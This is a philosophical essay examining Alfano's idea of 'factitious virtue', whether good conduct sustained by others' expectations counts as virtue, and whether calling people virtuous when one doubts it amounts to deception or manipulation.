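A promise of privacy works only if people believe it. Ben acts whenever he thinks the chance of being seen is above a third, so if he suspects that a supposedly private experiment has a hidden camera, he will behave like Anna. Alfano allows for this in his later work, where he proposes testing a disposition by varying whether people are, *or take themselves to be*, in the conditions that should bring it out. Researchers would therefore have to ask people afterwards whether they believed they were unseen, and couldn't be sure that someone like Ben would admit his doubts.

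Researchers can also show that some members of a group respond to an audience much more easily than they can say which ones. The dictators who kept to their gifts when Dana and colleagues offered them $9 to leave the game might have left for $9.50, and those who left might have stayed on another day. One unseen choice, like any single act, is a poor guide to the next. To judge one person's character, researchers would need to observe her many times when she thought she was alone. They would have to deceive her repeatedly, and the test would stop working once she found out.

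Friends and relatives have some advantage here because, over the years, they may discover by accident what someone did when she thought no one would ever know, such as paying a debt she could have ignored or doing a kindness that only its recipient mentioned. Such discoveries are few and unsystematic, and they provide little evidence of her motives, but they are closer to Glaucon's test than any number of public good deeds.

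Comparing groups would be enough for a first test of factitious virtue. Nobody seems to have followed people who had been called generous through all three situations in the table. Researchers could choose at random whom to praise, then give everyone several chances to help over the following months, some in public, some in private and some that they could avoid learning about. If praise increased helping only in public, it would have worked through reputation. If it also increased helping in private, but not when people could avoid knowing about the need, self-image would be the likelier explanation. If the praised people also looked for chances to help, and still did so long after they had forgotten the praise, it would have made them much more like Anna.

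## Does good conduct that depends on expectations count as virtue?

Suppose a woman gives generously for thirty years, always because she thinks of herself as generous and knows that her friends do too. Most philosophers in Aristotle's tradition would say that she lacks the virtue of generosity, since she gives for the wrong reasons. By 2015, Alfano had come to think that other people's expectations can be part of what it is to have a virtue.

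### Aristotle's citizen soldiers

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm character. The woman who gives to keep up her reputation knows what she is doing, and after thirty years her habit looks firm enough, but she does not choose to give for its own sake.

Aristotle describes five states that people mistake for courage. The one most like real courage is a close parallel to factitious virtue. It belongs to citizen soldiers, who face danger because their city honours brave men and despises cowards. He gives the example of Homer's Hector, who stays outside the walls of Troy to face Achilles because he dreads what Polydamas will say if he retreats. Aristotle thinks fairly well of such men because he considers shame and the desire for honour decent motives. He ranks them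 above soldiers who fight only because their officers will beat them if they don't.

According to Aristotle, professional soldiers, whose experience makes them look brave, are the first to run when the danger becomes too great, while citizen soldiers stay and die because they would be ashamed to flee. So conduct that depends on what others think can be dependable even in extreme danger and still not be a virtue.

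Aristotle thinks the brave man stands his ground because it is a fine thing to do. A citizen who wants honour will usually do the same, since cities mostly honour fine actions. But if his city starts to honour massacres, he has a reason to take part in one. Earlier in the book, Aristotle rejects honour as the aim of life because it depends more on the people who give it than on the person who receives it. He adds that people seem to want honour as evidence that they are good, which is why they want it from sensible people who know them. If the pupils in the tidy classroom had known that the staff didn't believe the compliment they were paying them, it would have given them no such evidence.

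### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. He thinks that people have both desires. Praise that we know we haven't earned gives us little satisfaction, he says, unless we are very vain. He compares it to compliments on a woman's complexion when she is wearing make-up.

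If the man whose colleagues wrongly toast his generosity only loves praise, he will enjoy the toast and do whatever brings more praise. If he wants to deserve praise, the toast will embarrass him, and he may either correct his colleagues or try to become as generous as they think he is. Smith ranks the love of virtue highest and the desire for a well-earned reputation just below it, and reserves the word "vanity" for wanting undeserved praise. By this standard, a person who tries to live up to a label such as "generous" is not vain. But wanting to deserve the label isn't enough to deserve it. She also has to care about the people she gives to, and then she has a reason to give that doesn't depend on the label.

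Kant is stricter in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He says that when a love of honour happens to make someone do her duty, her conduct deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. He is more hopeful in his *Anthropology* of 1798, where he compares civilised people to actors. They feign affection, modesty and respect, but deceive no one because everyone knows the convention. Kant thinks that people who play these parts for long enough gradually acquire the virtues they imitate. He likens such manners to small change, which is better than no money and can eventually be exchanged for gold, though at a loss.

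Kant says we should value even the appearance of goodness in other people, but be merciless towards the illusion of goodness in ourselves, because out of self-love we use it to hide our faults. This warning applies to virtue labelling, which he otherwise seems to endorse, because the staff in the tidy classroom created that illusion in their pupils. Unlike Kant's actors, who know that they are partly performing, the pupils began with a false belief about themselves. Kant also expects the imitation to turn into real virtue in time, so he gives no reason to call it virtue before then.

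### The thought behind the act

In 2011, Alfano agreed with Bernard Williams that virtuous people rarely think about their own virtue. A kind person usually thinks "he needs it" or "it will cheer her up". Williams makes an exception for justice, since a just person may well choose an act because it is just, though she needn't think about whether she is just herself.

The motive behind an act matters because people with different motives would act differently if circumstances changed. Suppose a woman is about to lend her brother money when she learns that he will spend it on drink. If she was going to lend it because he needed help, she now has a reason to refuse and help him another way. If she was going to lend it because her family thinks of her as generous, she still has the same reason to lend it.

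A thought about oneself doesn't always make an act less virtuous, though. A tired nurse who is tempted to skip a safety check may tell herself that she isn't the kind of nurse who does that. If she normally makes the check because a mistake could harm a patient, the thought only helps her do it when she is tired.

Meeting another person's expectations is sometimes the right motive. When a reliable man drives to the station because his friend expects him, her expectation is a good reason to go, since she will be stranded if he doesn't. By contrast, dinner guests who hear a woman called generous may expect her to give, but they lose nothing if she keeps her money. The objection from motive is therefore much weaker for reliability and loyalty, which consist partly in responding to what others expect, than for generosity or courage.

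### Does a virtue have to last?

Factitious virtue also seems to fail Aristotle's demand for a firm character, because it may disappear once people stop reinforcing it. But that demand may be too strong. In *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, Luvisotto and Roessler discuss Thomas Hurka's argument against it. If a man kicks a dog for fun, we call the act vicious without asking whether he would do it again. And if a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, no committee would refuse him a medal on the grounds that the act might have been out of character.

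Luvisotto and Roessler reply that the committee would sound just as odd if it gave him the medal and added that it was making no comment on him as a person. They think even one act reveals something about a person's values, and so about which facts she treats as reasons. Those values can be hers even if they are patchy and change over time. Montaigne observed that a man may charge bravely into battle and later become distraught over a lawsuit.

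In *Can People Be Virtuous?*, his 2015 debate with Alfano on these questions, James Montmarquet made a similar point by comparing virtue to golf. A bad player's ball may bounce off a rock and land beside the hole by pure luck. A gifted young player with a still inconsistent swing can hit a superb shot that owes little to luck, though nobody could count on him to repeat it. Montmarquet also mentions Henry, the young soldier in *The Red Badge of Courage*, who runs from battle and later fights bravely. It would be absurd to mark down his later courage by averaging it with his earlier cowardice.

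If this is right, a woman could be truly generous this year and lose her generosity next year when her friends move away. A lasting disposition isn't enough for virtue either. Luvisotto and Roessler quote Nomy Arpaly's remark that a well-drilled soldier may be as firmly disposed to defend his city as a brave one, without being brave. So neither the woman's thirty years of giving nor the likelihood that she would have stopped without her friends proves whether she was generous. Her reasons for giving matter more.

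### Defining virtue by what everyone knows about it

In his contribution to the 2015 debate, Alfano reconsiders what "virtue" means. He uses a method that David Lewis developed from Frank Ramsey's work, and introduces it with a biblical story in which the prophet Nathan describes a role without naming anyone, then reveals who fills it. Nathan tells King David about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. When David says that the man deserves to die, Nathan answers that David is the man.

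To define a set of words this way, a philosopher collects the platitudes that contain them, meaning the things everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. She joins the platitudes into one long sentence, replaces each word she wants to define with a variable, and asks whether anything in the world fits the result. Lewis did this with words like "belief" and "pain", and argued that states of the brain fit. One advantage is that a word can have a meaning even if it refers to nothing.

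A much reduced version for generosity might use three platitudes:

- *G*: A generous person typically gives when there is good reason to.
- *S*: Things that are no reason for or against giving, such as a smell, typically don't affect whether she gives.
- *P*: Many people are generous.

With a variable in place of "generosity", the definition becomes:

there is a trait *x* such that *G*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) and *P*(*x*)

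If the situationists are right, no trait meets all three conditions, because smells and moods too easily sway the traits that people commonly have. Lewis allowed for such cases. A philosopher can settle for something that meets most of the conditions, which here means any two of the three:

(*G* and *S*) or (*G* and *P*) or (*S* and *P*)

A reliable but rare trait could meet *G* and *S*, and a common but easily swayed tendency to give could meet *G* and *P*. Ordinary stinginess could meet *S* and *P*, because many people keep their money regardless of situational influences such as smells. Alfano warns that a weakened definition may fit several things, and that philosophers then have to decide how to strengthen it again.

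His full version has nine families of platitudes. Besides the three above, they concern a virtuous person's feelings, her thoughts, the praise she merits, the links between virtues, people's desire to have them, and how consistent each virtue requires a person to be. To check whether a statement is a platitude, Alfano suggests that researchers ask people whether they agree with it and whether they think others would, and time their answers. Quick agreement on both counts would be good evidence.

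### Which platitude should go?

Alfano sorts the main responses to situationism by how each changes the full definition. Joel Kupperman is his example of a traditional virtue theorist.

| Philosopher | Drops the platitudes about | Adds platitudes about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupperman | How common virtue is | Nothing | Virtues are robust but rare |
| Doris | Resisting irrelevant features of situations, and the links between virtues | Nothing | Virtues are local |
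| Miller | How common virtue is | How common mixed traits are | Many people have traits that are neither virtues nor vices |
| Alfano | Resisting irrelevant features of situations | The influence of other people's expectations | Virtues are easier to attain but partly depend on others |

Alfano says that nobody seriously disputes that the unweakened definition fits nothing. That is plausible because the definition requires so much at once, but it doesn't mean that psychologists agree with the situationists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, very few psychologists today would accept the movement's original claims.

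Alfano thinks Kupperman's option is hard to accept because people are so convinced that virtue is common. They infer traits from very little evidence, and in Alfano's study of obituaries, the vast majority credited the dead person with several virtues. Philippa Foot, one of the founders of modern virtue ethics, agreed with Peter Geach that people need virtues as bees need stings. It would be odd to say that most people lack something they need in that way.

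Obituaries are poor evidence that people are virtuous, since mourners tend to leave out the faults, but they do show what people like to believe. Montmarquet answers the point about bees by arguing that people can need something and still have too little of it. For example, American students get discouraging results in mathematics tests, but nobody concludes that mathematics is unimportant or that the country is about to die out.

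Kupperman could also give up less by dropping only some of the platitudes in a family, which Alfano's method allows. The family about how common virtue is includes both "many people commit acts of generosity" and "many people are generous". Someone who thinks virtue is rare can keep the statement about acts, particularly if Hurka is right that a single act can deserve to be called generous.

Doris's option has a different drawback. Montmarquet imagines an English gentleman who is scrupulously honest in business but has lied to a prostitute. On Doris's approach, we might credit him with business honesty and sexual dishonesty and stop there. Montmarquet thinks we should look for a single picture of him that makes sense of both, which he compares to the work of a great portrait painter.

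Alfano's revision has a bigger drawback than he admits. He likes Lewis's method partly because it makes philosophers start from what everyone already knows, which stops them from changing the subject. But hardly anyone knows, or would quickly agree, that being generous consists partly in being thought generous by others. His addition would probably fail his own test for platitudes.

It also runs into a technical problem. Alfano says the platitude "people want to be courageous" can't help define courage, because the word appears inside a description of what someone wants. Lois Lane can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent, although they are the same man, so we can't safely replace words in such descriptions with variables. The platitudes Alfano adds face the same problem, because they put words like "courage" inside descriptions of what other people expect. He suggests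 in a note that careful rewording might solve the problem for desires, and perhaps it would work for expectations too, but he doesn't try it.

### From imitation to ingredient

Adding these platitudes marked a large change in Alfano's view. In 2011, he thought that labelling produced only a simulation of virtue, partly because public remarks change a person's self-image so easily that it is hardly internal to her, and because it needs frequent upkeep, unlike a traditional virtue. By 2015, he thought that the upkeep was part of the virtue. A person acts as others expect, which confirms their opinion of her, and he now called this feedback loop "partly constitutive" of having a virtue. He compared having a virtue to having a title or a social role. His account of how labelling works had hardly changed, but he no longer took dependence on other people as a sign that a virtue was only simulated.

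In 2000, the philosopher Maria Merritt had already taken a more cautious position, arguing that virtue ethicists should admit that people's virtues probably depend, throughout their lives, on particular relationships and settings. Alfano's dissertation borrows her idea of a "sustaining social contribution to character". Merritt thought this admission would cause much more trouble for followers of Aristotle than for followers of David Hume. Hume counted a trait as a virtue if it was useful or agreeable to its owner or to other people, and a trait can be useful even if it needs other people to sustain it. The University of Notre Dame's *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology* also cites doubts about Aristotle's psychology as a reason to explore other kinds of virtue ethics, such as Hume's.

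Merritt's position leaves room for a distinction, which Alfano's blurs, between expectations that support a motive and expectations that are the motive. Take two members of a church that visits prisoners. Ruth visits because the prisoners are lonely, though she would have stopped thinking about them years ago if her friends hadn't kept talking about them and counting on her to come. Tom visits because the congregation thinks of him as a compassionate man. Both would stop if the church closed, but until then only Ruth acts for a compassionate person's reasons. If a virtue needn't be permanent, Ruth can be compassionate, and the objection from motive applies only to Tom.

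Factitious virtue, as Alfano first described it, is like Tom's conduct. The labelled person reasons from what she is and what others expect of her, and doesn't consider the people she might help.

### Can other people be part of someone's character?

In *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses* (2016), Alfano and Skorburg defend the bolder view that other people's expectations can be part of a person's character. They start from the extended mind hypothesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. On this hypothesis, if a man with a failing memory writes everything down in a notebook and consults it constantly, some of his beliefs are in the notebook. Alfano and Skorburg suggest that character can extend beyond the body in a similar way.

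Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the hypothesis confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. Alfano and Skorburg concede that Alfano's book was open to the same objection, and they distinguish two claims that the book had conflated. Someone's character is *embedded* if it depends heavily on things outside her, and *extended* if some of those things are part of her character. Their main example of extended character is close friendship.

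Under their test, which comes from the philosopher Orestis Palermos, two systems count as parts of a larger one if the state of each keeps setting the parameters of the other. A system's state changes from moment to moment, and its parameters govern how it changes. A plant's state might be its height, and one parameter the amount of sunlight. A plant and the sun fail the test because the plant has no noticeable effect on the sun. Two close friends, Maya and Joan, might pass. What Maya does changes what Joan expects of her, and what Joan expects changes what Maya notices, wants and does, for as long as the friendship lasts.

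Most virtue labelling would not count as extended character. The collector who called the donors in Kraut's experiment generous spoke to them once and left. The staff in the tidy classroom kept repeating their compliment, but they were following instructions, so the pupils' behaviour presumably had little influence on what they said. So even if Alfano and Skorburg are right about friendship, the labelling experiments provide no clear examples of extended character.

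The test also probably doesn't prove enough. The number of foxes in a wood affects how fast the rabbits die, and the number of rabbits affects how fast the foxes breed. Each population keeps setting the other's parameters, so the two form a single system, but the rabbits are not part of the foxes' cunning. Maya and Joan may likewise form a system worth studying as a whole, but Maya's honesty may still be hers alone.

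Alfano and Skorburg report Robert Rupert's argument that, if embedding explains the same cases as extension, we should prefer embedding because it is the more conservative hypothesis. They take no position on whether he is right about the mind. For character, his argument seems a good reason to stop at embedding. We can explain everything about Ruth, including why she would stop visiting if the church closed, without counting her friends as part of her compassion.

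Alfano and Skorburg improve on the original idea of factitious virtue in one respect, by suggesting that friends' expectations can change which reasons a person is sensitive to. If Joan's expectations make Maya better at noticing when a remark would mislead someone, they have helped give her an honest person's motive. That would make Maya like Ruth, whether or not Joan is part of Maya's character.

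### When the audience leaves or gets it wrong

Suppose Maya moves abroad and loses touch with Joan. If Joan's expectations were part of Maya's honesty, Maya has already lost some of it, much as a mayor loses his title when his term ends, although nothing in him has changed. If her honesty merely depended on those expectations, she still has it at first, though it may weaken over the next few years. The comparison with the mayor seems wrong, because nobody would say that Maya became less honest as soon as she lost touch with Joan. Alfano accepts that his current account makes virtue more fragile, and regards this as the tradeoff for making it easier to attain.

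The problem is harder when the audience stays but expects the wrong thing. Suppose a nurse's colleagues have always expected her to report her mistakes. She then moves to a ward where everyone hides mistakes and calls it loyalty, and she soon does the same. Alfano doesn't have to call her new conduct virtuous. He drops only the platitudes about irrelevant features of situations, and still holds that a virtuous person acts when there is good reason to and in ways that merit praise. There is no good reason to hide mistakes that could kill patients, and hiding them doesn't merit praise.

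Suppose a hospital worker reports her mistakes only because her colleagues expect it. If new colleagues expected her to hide them, she would have no reason of her own to resist, which raises the question of whether she was honest before. People most need honesty when those around them would rather not hear the truth. Honesty that depends on other people's expectations fails in those cases, even if it works well in a good hospital.

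Montmarquet raises a similar problem about vice. If people acquire virtues through loops of expectation, they presumably acquire vices the same way, so the loop itself doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones. Alfano could say instead that a vice is a virtue whose loop never started, but then it is unclear why we should blame anyone for having a vice.

Much also depends on what counts as a good reason. Montmarquet discusses Hanna, a former concentration camp guard in the film *The Reader*, who left prisoners locked in a burning church. At her trial, she asks the judge what he would have done. By a strict standard, she had every reason to unlock the door, and most people may not be very kind. Many more will pass if the standard makes allowances for how people usually behave in such a position. We can't work out which standard to use by collecting platitudes, so we can't learn how common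 virtue is that way.

### Who deserves the praise?

Montmarquet's main objection concerns responsibility. He thinks Alfano's claim about virtue is a truism if it means only that people need outside help to become courageous. If it means that the courage itself is shared with the helpers, he thinks it is false, because when we praise Jones for her courage, we are not praising something spread among everyone who encouraged her.

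Alfano could answer that a property can belong to one person even if it consists partly in other people's attitudes. A singer is popular only because people like her, but the popularity is still hers. This answers the worry about where the virtue is, but it doesn't show that the virtuous person deserves credit for it. We don't admire a singer just for being popular, without knowing what she did to earn it.

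Other people may deserve some of the credit for a person's virtue even when it is real. Aristotle thought that good character depended on a good upbringing, and we can thank a woman's parents for her honesty without admiring her any less. But she can now be honest without their help. It is harder to know what to admire in someone who needs encouragement every time she does the right thing.

Montmarquet accuses Alfano of "dumbing down" virtue. Schools could redefine mathematical ability so that most children had it, but this wouldn't help the children solve any problems. Redefining virtue, he says, is no more use to someone lying by the road in need of a Good Samaritan. This is a fair criticism of the redefinition, which won't make anyone stop to help, but not of labelling people virtuous, which will make more people stop if Alfano is right about its effects.

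Montmarquet also says that there is nothing especially praiseworthy about responding to social cues as such. He allows that doing what others expect takes real courage when it is very hard, as it was for the cavalry in the Charge of the Light Brigade. But he thinks people show real generosity and helpfulness only when they act without social prompting, and that such virtue is rare. That seems too strict, because Ruth's concern for the prisoners is real even though her friends prompt her to visit them.

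### Would the word still be praise?

Words like "generous" both describe and praise people. In *Normativity of Factitious Virtue Epistemology* (2020), Uehara asks whether they could still do both if we revised them as Alfano suggests. The paper is mainly about intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, but Uehara thinks the problem extends to moral ones.

Uehara sees no great obstacle to putting Alfano's proposal into practice, since people could well use labels and their surroundings to bring out better conduct in one another. But the result may no longer seem worth wanting. If we hear that a colleague has "factitious open-mindedness", we can predict that he will listen to objections, but it is doubtful that the description is to his credit. It would also be strange to advise someone to cultivate only an artificial kind of honesty.

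Alfano could reply that, after his later revision, we could drop the adjective "factitious" and call the colleague open-minded. But if everyone understood that calling a woman generous meant partly that her friends had got her to give, it would be less of a compliment. This would also make labelling less effective. As Badhwar pointed out, people act on such labels because they want to live up to them, and they would have less reason to live up to a word they no longer admired.

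The revised concept might also encourage the wrong kind of effort. If being generous consists partly in being thought generous, anyone who wants the virtue has a new reason to look after her reputation. Alfano says that labels work only on people who have a roughly correct conception of the virtue, but if those people accepted his conception, the labels could work less well.

Uehara leaves open whether the revised concept would lose its moral force, and suggests studying the history of comparable ideas, perhaps including that of rights, to see how their force survived or changed. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate revision "conceptual engineering", but it isn't clear that the concept of virtue needs anything so drastic. If we stop insisting that a virtue must be able to survive without any help, the ordinary concept includes Ruth. It still excludes Tom, because he visits the prisoners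 without caring much about them.

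## Is it right to call people virtuous when they may not be?

Alfano recommends calling people virtuous whether or not they are. Anyone who follows his advice will sometimes praise people for virtues she believes they lack. In his dissertation, Alfano imagines a critic who calls this a noble lie and finds it despicable. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates proposes telling the citizens that a god mixed gold, silver, iron or bronze into their souls, so that each class will accept its place. The charge is most awkward when the speaker calls someone honest, because she is then being dishonest in the hope of making that person honest.

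In an interview about his new book, *The Honesty Crisis*, Christian Miller says that people act honestly when they don't intentionally distort the facts as they see them (Miller's Book Review, 2026, a newsletter that isn't his own). A grandmother who wrongly thinks her grandson is generous, and tells him so, is honest but mistaken. The charge of dishonesty applies to speakers who doubt the label they give.

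The objection also applies, in a milder form, to speakers who don't care whether the label is true. Miller describes bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, as presenting made-up things as fact for some other purpose, without caring whether they are true. A teacher who calls her students virtuous regardless of the facts has a better purpose than most bullshitters, but she still fits the description.

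### Does it help if the label comes true?

Alfano replies first that a label, like a placebo or a self-fulfilling prophecy, turns out to be true. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Badhwar thinks this ably defends the beliefs involved. It may show that the pupil is reasonable to go on believing that she is tidy, but it doesn't show that the teacher was honest, because that depends on what the teacher believed when she spoke. A man who sells a car by saying that it has passed its safety inspection has lied, even if it passes the next morning.

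The reply also overstates what labelling does. As Alfano concedes, labelling makes it true only that the pupils act tidily, not that they are tidy. Even conduct improves in only some of the people who hear a label. If we take Kraut's figures at face value and assume that the compliment put nobody off, then of every 100 donors who heard it and met the second collector, 47 would have given anyway, 15 gave because of it, and 38 gave nothing. Some of the 47 may have given more than they otherwise would. But the 38 didn't even act as the label described, and the first collector couldn't have known in advance who they would be.

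Alfano's reply does justify a different remark, a prediction. Suppose a teacher has found that classes usually keep their room tidy after she says she expects them to. She can then say "I think you're going to keep this room tidy" and believe it, partly because she knows the effect of saying it. She has evidence for the prediction before she makes it. The pupils may wrongly suppose that she has seen something promising in them, so the remark isn't perfectly candid, but it is much better than telling them that they are already tidy.

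### A command in disguise

Alfano's second reply is that labelling isn't really assertion. When a schoolteacher tells Billy that she will see him in her office after school, she sounds as if she is making a prediction, but she is ordering him to come. In the same way, Alfano suggests, someone who says "Lloyd Blankfein, you are so very generous" may be telling Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, that he had better donate his bonus. The rule that people should assert only what is true doesn't apply to commands, which are neither true nor false, so a label used this way would not be a noble lie.

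He is right that the form of a sentence doesn't settle what a speaker is doing with it. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, point out that a speaker could use "He should be here by now" to state a fact, order someone to fetch the man, blame him or make a threat. But Billy has to recognise that the teacher's remark is an order. If he takes it as an idle prediction, he has no reason to turn up.

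If Blankfein recognises the remark as a command, he learns what the speaker wants but nothing about himself, so he has no reason to change his self-image. He has received an exhortation, which by Alfano's own account implies that he lacks the virtue. If he doesn't recognise the command, he takes the remark as a sincere description of his character. The speaker needs him to make that mistake for the label to change his self-image, so she is deceiving him, whatever we call her speech act.

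A remark may be both an assertion and a request, but the request doesn't excuse the speaker from telling the truth. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be describing the room and asking someone to shut the window. If the room is warm and she only wants the window shut because of the noise, she has still said something false.

The account works better for other people's expectations than for self-image. A host at a fundraising dinner who introduces a banker as "our most generous friend" may deceive nobody, because everyone in the room, including the banker, knows that a request for money is coming. The banker may well give, because refusing would be embarrassing. The host hasn't lied, but he has pressured the banker in front of an audience, and people can reasonably resent that.

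A speaker who escapes the rule about truth is still bound by other rules. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Illocutionary Normativity*, Marsili gives the examples that people should promise only what they intend to do and that advice should be in the hearer's interest. Commands presumably require authority. A teacher has some authority over Billy after school, but it is hard to think of anyone with the authority to order a banker to give away his bonus.

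Alfano also calls labelling "performative". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a performative as a sentence in which a speaker describes herself as performing a speech act, such as "I assert that George is the culprit", so "You are generous" isn't one. Alfano may have meant the more familiar idea of making something so by saying it, as a monarch does when knighting someone. That would suit his later comparison of virtues with titles, but a knighthood depends on a convention that everybody understands, and nobody has the authority to make people generous by declaring that they are.

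*Toward a pragmatic account and taxonomy of valuative speech acts* offers a more promising candidate. It treats ascribing value as a distinct kind of speech act, which is more about the person who values than about what she values. On this account, "you are generous" mainly expresses the speaker's esteem, but it still gives her a weak commitment to truth. If that commitment requires her to hold the attitude she expresses, she breaks it when she privately thinks the man is stingy.

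Alfano seems to have become more cautious about this reply. In his 2013 book, he includes a section among his "speculative conjectures" on what kind of speech act it is to label someone, separate from the section that answers the charge of feigned praise. Badhwar's summary of his defence mentions only the argument that labels come true.

### Steering people

A person can manipulate others without lying to them, so Alfano also has to show that labelling doesn't wrongly interfere with people's choices. In the book, he compares his "moral technology" with the nudges recommended by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, which steer people towards better choices while leaving every option open. One example is enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Alfano thinks labelling is less worrying than nudging. He says it may steer a person, but "is not an attempt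 to steer her too much". He adds that people can use moral technology on themselves, and that it aims to improve their thoughts and feelings as well as their behaviour.

Sarkissian (2017), in *Situationism, Manipulation, and Objective Self-Awareness*, is broadly sympathetic to Alfano's project but finds these answers weak. Putting healthy food on a prominent shelf doesn't obviously steer anyone more than a public compliment does. People can use such techniques on themselves, but that shows only that one use is innocent, and Alfano mostly recommends labelling other people. Critics of nudges also object to intentional steering in general, whether or not it works by changing thoughts and feelings.

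Working through people's thoughts may make labelling worse. Sarkissian quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions or forms goals, and that only the prevention of harm can justify it. Sarkissian finds this too strict, because it is hard to say what counts as perverting a decision. It is unclear, for example, whether a restaurant manipulates its guests if it plays music so that they will stay and eat more. But false labels are a fairly clear case, because the labelled pupil reasons from a false premise that her teacher planted, whereas an employee who stays in a pension scheme by default needn't believe anything false.

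Sarkissian's own defence is that nobody can avoid influencing other people. A restaurant that turns off the music still affects its guests, who then eat in awkward silence, and a teacher who gives up jokes influences her students by being dull. He draws on the classical Confucian thinkers, who paid close attention to how a person's clothes, posture and tone of voice affect others, and he cites psychological research on why people can't stop sending such signals. He concludes that the only question left is how to influence others well.

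The argument that influence is unavoidable is persuasive about music and tone of voice. A teacher must have some expression on her face, so she may as well choose a friendly one. But she can avoid deceiving her pupils, because she doesn't have to say anything about whether they are tidy, let alone something false.

Sarkissian's test for acceptable influence is more useful. He says influence becomes objectionable if it leads people to decisions they would otherwise reject, conflicts with their values, harms them or others, undermines their agency, or involves them in a scheme they wouldn't in principle consent to. Most people would like to be more generous, so labelling usually meets the condition about values. Uehara thinks that Alfano's methods interfere with individuals only mildly, even compared with nudges, and that people would therefore probably accept them. The condition about consent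 is harder to meet. A man may be glad that his friends helped him become more generous and still object to how they did it, if he learns that they spent years telling him something none of them believed.

### Miller's second layer of secrecy

In Nautilus, Christian Miller describes a teacher who suspects that some of her pupils cheated on their homework. Before an important test in a crowded classroom, she tells them that they are such a trustworthy class that she isn't worried about copying and won't separate them. Miller finds the idea clever but disturbing. The praise works only if it sounds heartfelt, so the teacher must use her pupils' trust in her to make them believe something she thinks is false. He says that many people would call this hypocritical, deceptive, manipulative and a violation of autonomy.

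He adds that a committed labeller would also have to hide the practice itself. The more people hear about it, the more they will suspect that compliments are strategic, so she would be annoyed with anyone who wrote an article explaining it. (She would presumably be annoyed with Alfano too.)

Suspicion about praise does the most harm to people who deserve it. Suppose that one class in five is tidy. If a teacher praises only the tidy classes, a class that hears her praise can be sure it is tidy. If she also praises half of the untidy classes, she praises two untidy classes for every tidy one, so a praised class that knows her habits should put its chance of being tidy at only a third. If she praises every class, her praise carries no information, and a tidy class can no longer learn from her that it has done well.

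Miller makes a related point about white lies in the 2026 interview. A man who pretends to love an outfit his wife is trying on will have to pretend again each time she wears it. If she finds out, she may wonder whether she can trust him about more important things. He could have told her the truth tactfully, and Miller cites studies suggesting that people overestimate how much such honesty hurts. Labelling has the same problems, and the person doing it may have to keep up the pretence for much longer.

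Miller does allow some lies. He thinks that a person hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis must lie to protect them, and that a kind falsehood may be right when someone is struggling with her mental health. By that standard, it might be right for a friend to tell a suicidal man that he is stronger than she thinks he is, but an untidy classroom would hardly justify a lie.

### Could a label work if everyone knew its purpose?

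Doctors have faced a similar problem with placebos, and some have tried giving them openly. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues reported a trial of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Some received no treatment. The researchers gave the others pills, telling them that the pills contained no active ingredient but that placebos can set off real healing processes. After three weeks, 59 per cent of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those who received no treatment. Later trials have found benefits mainly in the symptoms that patients report, and much less in what doctors can measure.

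Even if a placebo can work without deception, a label may not. Kaptchuk's patients could believe everything the researchers told them and still believe that the pill might help. A teacher who explained labelling openly would have to say something like "I've no reason to think you're tidy, but I'm going to call you tidy because it will make you tidier". A child who believed this would have no reason to believe that she is tidy, which is the belief that is meant to make her tidier.

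Placebos may also work in ways that labels don't. In *Placebo effects and informed consent*, Alfano (2015) argues that placebo effects are a loose group of mechanisms, including the fulfilment of expectations, conditioning, and feedback between attention and bodily sensation. Conditioning doesn't require a false belief. For example, the smell of a dentist's surgery can make a woman tense even if she has only come to collect a friend. Feeling better is also much of what a patient wants from a pill, but feeling more generous doesn't by itself help anyone.

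A label might still affect what people expect of each other after its purpose has been explained. If a whole class knows why the teacher calls it tidy, each pupil may still expect the others to play along, and so tidy up too. But then saying "Let's all keep this room tidy" should work about as well as the label.

Alfano's paper on placebos suggests a compromise in which patients agree beforehand that a doctor may withhold information or mislead them. Because telling patients about a treatment changes its effects, he finds some support for such authorised concealment and authorised deception, and thinks the same reasoning may even support outright deception. Miller defends labelling by comparing it with placebos in clinical trials. But volunteers in such trials normally know that they may get a sugar pill, whereas the pupils in the tidy classroom had not agreed to anything.

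Adults could agree to be called virtuous whether or not they are. A nervous speaker might ask a friend to tell her before every talk that she is brave, whatever the friend really thinks. This wrongs nobody, though she may find it hard to forget that she asked. The followers of Epicurus did something more promising when they imagined a good man watching them, because they could do this while knowing that he wasn't there. Similarly, a woman can ask herself what a generous person would do without first deciding that she is generous.

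Nobody seems to have compared explained and unexplained labels in an experiment. For now, the placebo trials give little reason to expect that open labelling would change how people see themselves.

### Saying something true instead

The teacher in Miller's example has several honest options before the test.

| What she could say | What she has to believe | Could she explain why she said it? |
|---|---|---|
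| "You are an honest class" | That they are honest | Not if she doubts it |
| "I think you'll be honest in this test" | That they probably will be | Yes, though it might work less well |
| "It was honest of you to own up last week" | That somebody really did own up | Yes |
| "I hope you'll do your own work" | Nothing about them, but she must really hope so | Yes |
| "I'm going to trust you not to copy" | That the risk is worth taking | Yes, if she really takes it |

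Praising an act is the safest choice when there is an act to praise, and for adults it may work as well as praising character. A teacher who looks carefully will usually find an act to praise, even in a difficult class. She could still mislead a pupil by praising one small kindness so lavishly that he thinks she is judging his whole character.

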